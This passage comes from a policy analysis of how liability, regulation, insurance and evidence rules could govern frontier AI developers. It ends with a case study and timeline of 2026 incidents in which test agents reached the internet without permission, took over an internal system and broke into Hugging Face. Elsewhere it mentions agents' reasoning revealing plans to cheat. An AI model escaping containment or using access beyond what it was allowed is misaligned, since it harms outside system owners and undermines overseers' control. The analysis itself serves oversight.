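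Liability does well on most of the tests when the victim can trace a break-in, provided that the law lets the victim recover cleanup costs. It does badly in a catastrophe, where the developer is unlikely to be able to pay for all the damage and the cause is often hard to trace.

### Why both can work better than either

Most dangerous industries face regulation and lawsuits at once. In his 1983 model, Shavell explains why this can be sensible.

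Each company in the model knows how much harm, *h*, it would do in an accident, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies. A company can spend *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). Society's total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. But a company with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

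Here min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Under liability, the company spends too little on care if victims sometimes fail to sue or the harm exceeds its assets. Regulation is flawed because the regulator cannot tell the companies apart and has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

When companies face both a regulatory standard and civil liability, the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous ones to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore lower the standard, which spares the safer companies some needless expense.

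Shavell works through an example in which harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The best standard without liability is $86.12 of care per company. Adding liability changes it as follows:

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard when used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
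| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make any company do more than the standard requires, so adding it to the standard achieves nothing. At the other extreme, if victims always sued and companies could always pay, liability alone would lead companies to take the right amount of care.

Joint use also fails when victims always sue but all companies have the same limited assets. Liability alone leads a company to take the right care if it could pay for the harm it might cause. A low standard would only make some of those companies overspend on care, and a standard high enough to affect the others would make liability redundant. Patrick Schmitz showed in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000) that combining the two can still help if companies differ in wealth. The standard then sets a minimum for poor companies, while rich ones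 take further care because they could be sued. AI companies do differ in wealth, and a start-up may train a model nearly as dangerous as Google's.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave a different reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). They considered a negligence rule under which companies do not know how much care a court will demand. A company that is slightly unsure may take extra care. If it has almost no idea what the court will decide, extra care does little to protect it from liability, so it may take too little and hope for a lenient judge. A regulatory minimum corrects this shortfall, and the regulator can set it lower than would be right without liability. The argument fails if courts' demands are clear, or if uncertainty has already made companies too careful. Frontier developers face a great deal of uncertainty, because courts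 have barely begun to decide what reasonable care requires of them.

Officials may also know something about the danger that companies don't. In an extension of the model, Shavell adds an amount of harm that only the regulator can see, while companies assume its average of $10,000. When the true amount is $20,000, the best standard alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. When it is zero, companies are already too careful and it is best to set no standard. A government is in a similar position if it has intelligence about terrorists that it cannot share.

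All these results depend on officials being able to tell whether a company meets the standard. That assumption is reasonable for a firewall or a log, but not for a rule that a model must never deceive anyone.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that adding liability to regulation can do harm, because when courts make mistakes, companies face unpredictable lawsuits and may abandon work that would have benefited society more than it benefited them. They conclude that a company that complies with safety standards should face no tort liability in some situations and only smaller penalties in others. The worry about lost benefits applies to AI, but their remedy relies on officials learning in advance how risky each company is. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a frontier model, so it would be unwise to give up lawsuits in exchange for a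 standard that may be wrong.

### A $100 billion example

Suppose a developer's agents could cause $100 billion of harm. Without a safeguard, the chance of this is 2 per cent a year. A safeguard costing $50 million a year cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent, and one costing $200 million a year cuts it to 0.1 per cent. The developer is strictly liable and cares only about its expected costs.

Society's yearly cost is the price of the safeguard plus the expected harm:

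- No safeguard: 2% × $100 billion = $2 billion.
- The $50 million safeguard: $50 million + 0.5% × $100 billion = $550 million.
- The $200 million safeguard: $200 million + 0.1% × $100 billion = $300 million.

The $200 million safeguard is best for society. But if the developer can pay only $20 billion, it calculates its own costs from that figure. The $50 million safeguard costs it $50 million + 0.5% × $20 billion = $150 million, while the $200 million safeguard costs it $200 million + 0.1% × $20 billion = $220 million. The developer therefore picks the $50 million safeguard, which saves it $70 million a year but costs society an extra $250 million.

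Two legal requirements could change its choice. Compulsory insurance of $40 billion would raise the sum that victims can reach to $60 billion. A duty to keep logs would help victims trace the harm to this developer. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost in each situation:

| Situation | Sum it expects to pay after a disaster | No safeguard | $50 million safeguard | $200 million safeguard | Its choice |
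|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $20 billion, always traced | $20 billion | $400m | $150m | $220m | $50 million |
| Insurance raises this to $60 billion | $60 billion | $1,200m | $350m | $260m | $200 million |
| Victims can trace only half of such harms | $30 billion | $600m | $200m | $230m | $50 million |
| Logging raises tracing to 90% | $54 billion | $1,080m | $320m | $254m | $200 million |

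Liability makes developers pay for harm, but regulation has to provide for insurance and logging. An official must check that the insurance is in force, and an inspector must check that the logs are complete and that the agent cannot access them.

The developer switches to the better safeguard once it expects to pay more than $37.5 billion in damages if the harm occurs. At $37.5 billion, the extra $150 million spent on safeguards equals the expected damages it saves. If victims can collect up to $60 billion, they must be able to trace more than 62.5 per cent of such harms to the developer for it to switch. If they can collect only $20 billion, even perfect tracing would not be enough, so logging cannot replace insurance.

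A negligence rule would help a little. If courts treated the $200 million safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that bought it would owe nothing after an accident. The developer would then choose that safeguard if it expected to pay more than $30 billion for an accident without it. Shavell finds more generally that an injurer with limited assets has a stronger incentive to take care under negligence, because due care removes its liability completely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. Courts would need to be able to tell whether the safeguard was in place.

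The insurance row assumes that the insurer charges less for the better safeguard. If the insurer cannot tell which safeguard the developer uses, it charges the same premium for both. A developer that still has $20 billion of its own at stake then goes back to the $50 million safeguard, and one whose policy covers the whole $60 billion has no financial reason to buy any safeguard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot.

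It is also doubtful that any insurer would sell the policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap, and may find AI catastrophes impossible to insure because nobody knows how likely they are. For comparison, the compulsory scheme for American nuclear plants pools contributions from the whole industry and can provide roughly $16 billion after an accident. If our developer could buy only $10 billion of cover, victims could collect at most $30 billion, and the developer would stay with the cheaper safeguard even with perfect logs.

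A legislature could require companies to own enough assets instead. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. In the example, that average is only $100 million a year with the better safeguard, but a developer would need $100 billion to qualify. But Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that a complete ban on those who cannot pay may be best for accidents in which people control how much harm occurs rather than how likely it is. A developer can control both when an agent might escape, by making the escape less likely and by shutting the agent down quickly to limit the damage.

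A simpler remedy for a subsidiary with too few assets is to make its parent company liable too. Shavell includes this among his solutions and notes that it works best when the parent has money at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. It doesn't help if the parent also has too few assets.

The law could instead order the developer to buy the $200 million safeguard. This works even if the developer cannot pay damages or victims cannot trace the harm. The expected penalty for disobeying has to exceed the $70 million a year that the developer with $20 billion would save. California's $1 million for one violation is far too small, while the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $40 billion would be enough if the authorities caught more than about 6 per cent of such breaches. But an official who does not know which safeguard works may order the wrong one.

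The order also would not make the developer pay for the risk that remains. Suppose a model is worth $250 million a year to the developer and nothing to anyone else. After buying the safeguard, the developer still gains $50 million a year, so it keeps running the model, although society's total cost is $300 million. If victims could collect up to $60 billion from the developer and always trace the harm to it, the developer's own cost would be $260 million, and it would switch the model off.

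### Should regulation or liability lead?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should play an important but subsidiary role. If they could choose only one instrument, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should come first, with other instruments filling the gaps.

Both sides want both instruments, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues value tort law because a court can judge each case on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and because companies find it harder to lobby courts in many states than one agency. Damages also raise the cost of breaking a rule, which helps where officials have trouble detecting breaches. But they worry that courts move slowly. Most claims settle, so judges get few chances to develop the law,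 and a final judgment can take years.

Weil starts from the fact that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the tonne because it can measure emissions, but nobody can measure how much risk a particular decision in an AI laboratory adds. The harm should be easier to trace than the harm from climate change, so he would make developers pay for it when it happens. He adds that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices, but not at making them look for new ones.

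Weil has the stronger argument about knowledge. A regulator must estimate the same risks as a court, but earlier and with less information. Developers that expect to pay for harm also have a reason to use what they know, including things no official would think to ask about.

Still, the argument assumes that developers judge their own risks accurately. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the company most willing to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its danger. If three of four developers hold back a risky model and the fourth releases it, the public is still exposed to the risk. Liability does little to stop a company that is sure it will never have to pay damages, but a required safeguard applies to that company too. Negligence law can even discourage a company from learning about its risks, because its records may help a plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues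 suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document those risks.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are right that ordinary damages cannot deter harms larger than a company's resources. Weil accepts this and relies on his proposal for punitive damages after smaller accidents.

Such awards can themselves exceed the developer's assets, the problem they are meant to overcome. Weil gives the example of a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. If the smaller accident had only a 1 in 20 chance of happening, making the developer bear the full risk would require an award of $40 billion, twice what the developer in our example can pay.

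His other answer is compulsory insurance, with the required cover increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid". It is regulation by most definitions, because an official would have to decide how much cover each model needs and stop a developer that lacks it. He would also apply the requirement when a developer deploys a system, which would be too late for an agent that escapes from a test. A legislature that adopted his idea should require the insurance before dangerous testing begins.

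The two sides also disagree about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite it as an example of a legislature adapting tort law to a dangerous industry. Weil thinks it is a poor model for AI, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a powerful AI system. He therefore thinks AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The worked example supports him, because even a developer with $100 billion would choose the $50 million safeguard if a law capped liability at $20 billion. A cap makes sense only if the law also requires a safeguard that officials know is good enough.

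Developers may escape lawsuits, which counts against putting liability first, at least for now. Both sides accept that tort law cannot deal with harms such as election disinformation, and a victim with only cleanup costs usually has no claim. Weil wants legislation to set liability rules in advance, which could allow claims for cleanup costs but could not solve the problem of harms such as disinformation. He also accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary where a foreign government tries to steal a model, because a developer may be unable to defend itself however much it would owe in damages.

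Administrative cost does not settle the dispute. Weil says strict liability is easier to apply than negligence because the court need not decide what a careful developer would have done. That is true of ordinary compensation, but the punitive damages he proposes require a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is at least as hard. Inspection costs money even in years without accidents, but in the worked example it would be worth up to $250 million a year per developer if it reliably moved developers from the cheaper safeguard to the better one.

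Regulation should therefore be the main instrument where the harm could exceed what a developer and its insurer can pay, and liability should be the main instrument for smaller harms that victims can trace. For some time, though, liability may have to cover more than those smaller harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues saw tort law as filling a gap until robust regulation arrived, and the state laws passed since mostly require documents and procedures. None of them would require our developer to buy the $200 million safeguard unless the developer had promised to do so in its own framework.

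### Matching duties to instruments

The same reasoning applies to the four kinds of duty in the AI laws: to disclose, to follow a procedure, to maintain a technical capability and to avoid an outcome. Damages are a poor way to enforce a duty to disclose, because a missing report injures nobody who could sue. An inspector can check whether a shutdown switch works by ordering a drill. The duty to avoid an outcome needs two rows in the table, because a developer could pay for the damage from a break-in but not from a catastrophe.

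| Duty | Leading instrument | Supporting instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To disclose, such as reporting an incident | Inspection | Civil liability | An official can see that a report is missing. A later lawsuit may uncover facts that the company left out |
| To follow a procedure, such as two approvals for a firewall exception | Inspection | Hard limit | Breaches often harm nobody at first. Software can refuse to open the firewall without both approvals and record who gave them |
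| To maintain a technical capability, such as a shutdown switch or a block on a test network | Hard limit | Inspection | The limit acts at once and does not depend on the developer's wealth. Inspectors have to check that it works and that nobody has switched it off |
| To avoid harm that the developer can pay for and victims can trace, such as a $2 million break-in | Civil liability | Inspection | The developer knows most about the risk and can choose its own precautions. Inspectors make sure that it keeps the logs victims need |
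| To avoid harm too large to pay for, such as mass deaths or $100 billion of damage | Inspection | Hard limit | Damages come too late and deter too little, so officials have to check required safeguards beforehand. Hard limits block the routes that engineers can foresee |

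## Legal and evidential links between the instruments

The instruments support each other only if evidence and findings from one can be used in another. Firewall logs must reach inspectors and then courts, and a breach of a safety rule helps a victim only if the judge takes it into account. Lawsuits can also undermine inspection, because a developer that fears them may stop looking for problems.

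### Getting the log to court

Suppose a firewall logs a test agent's connection to a third party's server, and an inspector copies the log. A year later, the server's owner sues and demands the same log. US federal courts accept a copy as authentic if its digital fingerprint matches the original's and a qualified person certifies the match, so the owner can use the copy to prove that the agent connected to the server.

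The log will often no longer exist. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that the state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. A California report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from a published document, but that rule does not cover logs.

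General American law fills part of the gap, because anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence. If a company does not, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. A system that automatically deletes logs after a month does not break these rules if it deletes them before anyone expects a lawsuit.

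A month is a realistic retention period for these records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Yet an attacker's tampering with a model's training data may go unnoticed for weeks or months, as Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out.

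Under a stricter rule in aviation, an American airline must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records after an accident until federal investigators take custody of them. The EU's code of practice for AI comes closer to this than the state laws do. Developers that sign it agree to report the chain of events and root cause of a serious incident, and to keep the records for five years. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the code did not explain how to find the root cause or what information to use.

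### What a retention duty would have to cover

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, want developers to start documenting before training, with the capabilities they intend and the risks they expect. Developers would then record each unexpected capability, each safety measure and the reasons for their trade-offs. This would help a court decide what the developer knew. Ezell and colleagues concentrate on what an investigator needs after an incident, such as the agent's activity and the tools it used. A good retention duty would need both:

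| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and commands, with times | What the agent did, and which instructions or outside text came first |
| The exact model version, its settings and the software around it | Whether the behaviour recurs when someone repeats the run |
| Firewall rules, exceptions, approvals and the agent's credentials | Whether engineers isolated the test, and who opened any gap |
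| Monitoring alerts and staff responses | When the developer knew, and how fast it acted |
| Changes to training and software since the last version | Whether a recent change introduced the problem |
| Earlier test results, risk assessments and staff objections | Whether the developer could have foreseen the harm |

The agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match how the model reached its answer, so it needs particular care as evidence. Repeating a run requires the original model, so a developer that deletes old weights destroys evidence even if it keeps every log.

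Storage is a weak objection to a duty to keep logs. Logging a million runs a day, at 100 kilobytes of text each, would take about 37 terabytes a year, which fits on two large hard drives. Agents that work for hours produce much more text, but developers already pay far more to run them than to store their logs.

Privacy is a stronger objection when the logs contain customers' conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest a short default retention period, which developers would extend for risky uses or when an investigation begins. Internal hacking tests rarely involve customers' data, so a legislature could require developers to keep those logs for several years. Any incident should also immediately stop automatic deletion.

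Victims may also be unable to get evidence that inspectors hold. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Kierans and colleagues note that the EU AI Act gives officials, but not victims, access to a developer's documentation. A victim can demand records directly from the developer in a lawsuit, but first has to know whom to sue. A legislature could require developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter. All 50 American states already require similar notice after thefts of personal data.

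According to Legal 500, a company harmed through a model it rents may have no contractual right to the supplier's help with a forensic investigation. It would do well to negotiate that right in advance.

### When breaking a rule proves negligence

If an inspector finds that a developer broke a safety law, a victim may be able to use the finding in court. California presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the victim belongs to the group it protects. The defendant can rebut the presumption. Illinois treats the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, which the jury can weigh against other evidence.

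A civil claim based on a broken rule can fail if the rule was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule that required pens for animals on deck, and waves swept a cargo of sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but their owner lost his claim because the rule was meant to prevent disease.

The victim of a $2 million break-in could lose for the same reason. SB 53's framework addresses catastrophic risk, so a judge may decide that the law was not meant to prevent break-ins of this size. The victim would also have difficulty proving causation, because a missing report does not cause the break-in it should have described. The missing report might cause a later break-in if a prompt report would have led officials to warn the next victim.

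A broken promise in the developer's own framework is more useful to the victim. If the framework requires two people to approve each firewall exception and only one did, the victim can show the jury that the developer skipped a precaution it had thought necessary. This gives lawyers another reason to keep frameworks vague. A legislature could avoid both problems by requiring isolated tests in the statute itself and stating that the rule protects the owners of outside computers.

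Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards already carry legal weight. They rely on *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a cheap precaution would have avoided a large loss. The US standards agency NIST suggests that developers have a plan for halting development of an unacceptably risky model, so a plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have one.

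Kierans and colleagues go too far when they say that a company without such a plan would be liable for any damage that follows, because the victim must still prove that a plan would have led the company to stop in time. NIST's suggestion is also so general that developers could satisfy it with plans they never use.

### When obeying a rule is a defence

Complying with a law usually helps a defendant much less than violating it hurts. American courts treat most safety rules as a minimum, and a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more. A developer that had filed every document SB 53 requires could still be negligent for leaving a firewall open.

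Legislatures sometimes give compliance more weight. Since 2018, Ohio has let a company defend itself against certain data breach claims by showing that it followed a recognised cybersecurity standard. Michigan went much further in 1995 and protected drug makers from almost all product liability claims over drugs that federal regulators had approved. It repealed that protection in 2023.

Federal law can block a claim altogether. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during a procedure. His lawsuit failed because a federal statute barred states from imposing "requirements" on medical devices that differed from federal ones, and the Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict would impose such a requirement.

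But the Court had allowed a similar lawsuit in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), because regulators had never properly examined that device's safety. They had checked only that it was equivalent to an older device, a review that took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The same distinction makes sense for AI. A federal agency has some claim to replace a jury's judgment if it has examined and approved a developer's test environment, but very little if it has only received documents.

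According to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, the Act's ban on new state duties covers transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsor's summary lists California's, New York's and Illinois's laws among those it would override. A negligence claim over an open firewall would probably survive this ban, but a claim that the developer should have hired a better auditor might not. Congress could add a clause preserving tort claims, but this would not save every claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that such a clause does not protect claims that conflict with a federal rule.

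The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also asks Congress to replace state AI rules with a national standard. The framework would keep state laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, according to Mondaq's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework*. State officials already use such laws to obtain records that could serve as evidence. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws in August, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. Officials might still be able to issue such subpoenas even if Congress displaced SB 53.

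Supporters of a national standard can fairly argue that developers should not have to file three versions of the same report. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have an opening, and even a moral duty, to protect their citizens. The two positions conflict only if Congress removes the duties that states impose on developers without replacing them with equally strong ones.

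### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour offers developers protection from lawsuits in return for accepting inspection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer-protection law.

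Ball would have the private bodies examine the whole company instead of one model, because developers update their models almost weekly and thresholds based on a model soon go out of date. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. He expects them to adapt faster than a government regulator, and his proposal includes safeguards against bodies competing by lowering their standards.

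The protection would not cover an agent that escapes from its developer's own test, since no customer has misused it. The protection would matter most when a criminal uses a model to steal or to attack a computer network. Negligence law already protects a careful developer from many of those claims, but the developer may have to prove in an expensive lawsuit that it was careful.

Similarly, California's SB 813 as first proposed would have shielded developers that met third-party standards from liability claims, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of the bill on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors.

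The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer grants any immunity. It makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can therefore tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find the developer negligent. The victim can presumably use the audit too, for instance if the auditor warned about the open firewall and nobody closed it.

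The law also says that it does not create liability *solely* for failing to meet a standard. This protects developers slightly, but a victim can still argue that the failure is one sign of carelessness among others.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose the "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require it to send officials its findings on individual developers, so a court may see an audit before a regulator does.

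The best argument for a stronger safe harbour is that voluntary inspection needs a reward. But the reward is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Suppose users' misuse of a model causes $100 million of harm a year, certification costs the developer $15 million, and the safeguards it requires would prevent $20 million of the harm:

| Share of harm that victims recover in court | What immunity saves the developer | Does it seek certification? | Harm left with victims |
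|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | No | $90 million |
| 30% | $30 million | Yes | $80 million |

In the first row, victims recover too little through lawsuits for the developer to want immunity. Better logs might raise the share they recover to 30 per cent, and the developer would then choose certification. Society would gain, because $15 million of spending would prevent $20 million of harm. But victims would bear the remaining $80 million, whereas without the safe harbour they would have recovered 30 per cent and borne only $70 million.

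Congress dealt with this problem for vaccines in 1986 by restricting lawsuits against manufacturers and setting up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Kierans and colleagues suggest a different compromise, a cap on liability for certified developers. Victims of ordinary accidents could still sue, but the cap, like the nuclear one, would weaken deterrence for the largest harms.

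A safe harbour also works only if the certifier can tell which developers are safe. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball's private bodies would face similar pressure if developers could choose among them. If a certificate ended a lawsuit at the start, the victim would never obtain the records that could show the certifier was wrong.

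California's weaker rule is better for now because nobody can certify how a model will behave. A certificate should count as evidence of care but not settle the case. A legislature could go a little further where verification is easier. For example, it could have courts presume that a developer isolated its tests carefully if an independent inspector had recently checked the firewall, and let the victim rebut the presumption with logs.

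### When fear of lawsuits stops the search for danger

Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability but thinks it gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks if they fear their own studies will become evidence. This problem is particularly serious for AI, since society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

Suppose a test costs $300,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a flaw, which would cost $10 million to fix. If it isn't fixed, the flaw has a 20 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. Without the test, the expected harm is $2 million (10% × 20% × $100 million). With it, the expected cost of testing and fixing is $1.3 million ($300,000 + 10% × $10 million), so the developer should test.

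But if victims could prove negligence in only a quarter of cases when nobody had tested, the developer would expect to pay $500,000 in damages and would save $800,000 by not testing. If it did test and then ignored the flaw, the victims would have the test result and would probably win.

Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often direct the investigation after a data breach and discourage investigators from writing down their findings, because a written report could help people who sue the company. The company, its insurer and other companies then learn less from the breach.

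The most direct remedy is to require the test. An inspector can easily check that a developer ran a specified test, but will find it much harder to tell whether the developer tried to find problems. A developer that fears a bad result can choose easy prompts or stop early. Ramakrishnan therefore wants officials or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. An outsider who chooses the test has less reason to avoid bad results, though a court could still order the developer to hand over the results.

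Protected reporting deals with that fear. American pilots can report their mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected. The system works partly because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train frontier models, so removing a developer's name from a report would seldom hide its identity.

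A legislature could instead protect the developer's analysis but not the underlying facts. Congress did this for American hospitals in 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation without having to disclose it to people who sue, but the patient's medical records remain available to them. If an AI agent escaped, its victims would get the logs and firewall settings, while the developer's study of what went wrong would go to the regulator in confidence. Lawyers could try to protect ordinary records by labelling them as analysis, so the law would have to list the records that can never be privileged. The retention table above would be a good starting point for that list.

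Staff who report a problem also need protection. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel that any member of the public could use, but an employee who reported a cover-up could still lose their job for it. The Act contains none of the whistleblower protections in an earlier federal proposal, as *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out.

The third remedy is to make developers more likely to be held liable when they skip tests. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that makers of asbestos products had to keep up with scientific knowledge and test their products, so they could not escape liability by failing to look for dangers. A court hearing an AI case could similarly presume that a developer was careless if it had skipped a standard test. If victims then won 90 per cent of cases instead of 25, the developer in the example would expect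 to pay $1.8 million if it skipped the test, so it would choose to spend $1.3 million on testing and repairs. Testing and repairs become the cheaper choice once victims can win more than 65 per cent of such cases.

Courts need a standard to judge which tests a developer should have run, so they would find it harder to fault one for missing a danger that nobody has yet thought to test for. Strict liability helps in such cases because the developer owes compensation whatever it knew. But a developer might still hide what it found, leaving victims unable to prove that its model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules can solve the whole problem, and he is probably right. Compulsory tests by outsiders are the best remedy for known dangers, while confidential reporting is more useful for new ones.

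### Insurers as private inspectors

An insurer that would have to pay for damage caused by an escaped agent has a financial reason to check the firewall. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) asks when that reason is strong enough to reduce harm. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but has an interest in the answer.

Insured companies may also take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging risky customers more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, monitoring them, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

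Trout first asks whether companies take too little care without insurance. They may do so because they could not pay for a disaster, are racing competitors, expect a government rescue, or have founders who are too optimistic. He finds several of these problems in frontier AI, especially for catastrophes. Insurers have less to correct when a product fails its own customers, because those customers can take their business elsewhere.

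Trout then asks whether insurers would check the risks they cover. Critics have found that some insurers cut prices to win customers without checking the risk, and that others encouraged box-ticking or the hiding of information. Trout thinks it would be best for one specialised insurer to cover a few major frontier AI developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then have a reason to want the others inspected, because it would share their losses.

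Since 1980, American nuclear operators have insured damage to their plants through a mutual company that they own. The company takes account of safety ratings from an inspection body that the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. But these operators run similar reactors with decades of records, while AI developers compete fiercely and would be reluctant to show their secrets to an insurer that their rivals own.

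The market for frontier AI does not meet most of Trout's conditions:

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | Yes, particularly against catastrophes |
| The policy covers catastrophes | Mostly not, because insurers cap or exclude them |
| The insurer can judge the risk | Partly; it can check security, but not predict a model's behaviour |
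| Developers cannot avoid a strict insurer | No, since neither the three state laws nor the EU AI Act makes them buy cover |

The sums insured are also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.3 per cent of the cost of the $100 billion disaster in the earlier example. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general business policies.

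Trout does not expect the right kind of insurer to appear without a law. He proposes a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes and bars "pure captives", insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself. A captive would leave the developer inspecting itself with its own money. He thinks a broad mandate for routine claims would be worse because many insurers could compete for that business with cheap policies and few checks.

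The same evidence problem arises when a victim makes a claim. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes scoring each possible loss on how well technical controls contain it, whether anyone could reconstruct it from the evidence, and whether an insurance policy would cover it. A developer with a good firewall might find that its policy excludes losses caused by an escaped agent, or that it lacks the logs to support a claim. The method still needs testing on a large set of real incidents, but it would let a company find these gaps before an accident.

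An insurer wants good logs before an accident because they help it judge the risk, but after one it pays less if the victim cannot prove what happened. An insurance mandate should therefore require insurers to send serious inspection findings to the regulator, and should forbid policies that penalise a developer for preserving evidence or notifying a victim.

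## The 2026 agent breaches as a test of all three

OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents, so anyone can trace what technical limits, official inspection and civil liability each did and when. Two other breaches from that summer are useful comparisons. In one, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal. In the other, Anthropic ran hacking tests on machines it wrongly assumed were isolated.

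### From the first warnings to the August reports

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Most of these dates come from the report by OpenAI:

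| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to a hacking test. They decide that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and start repairs |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
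| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents did it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

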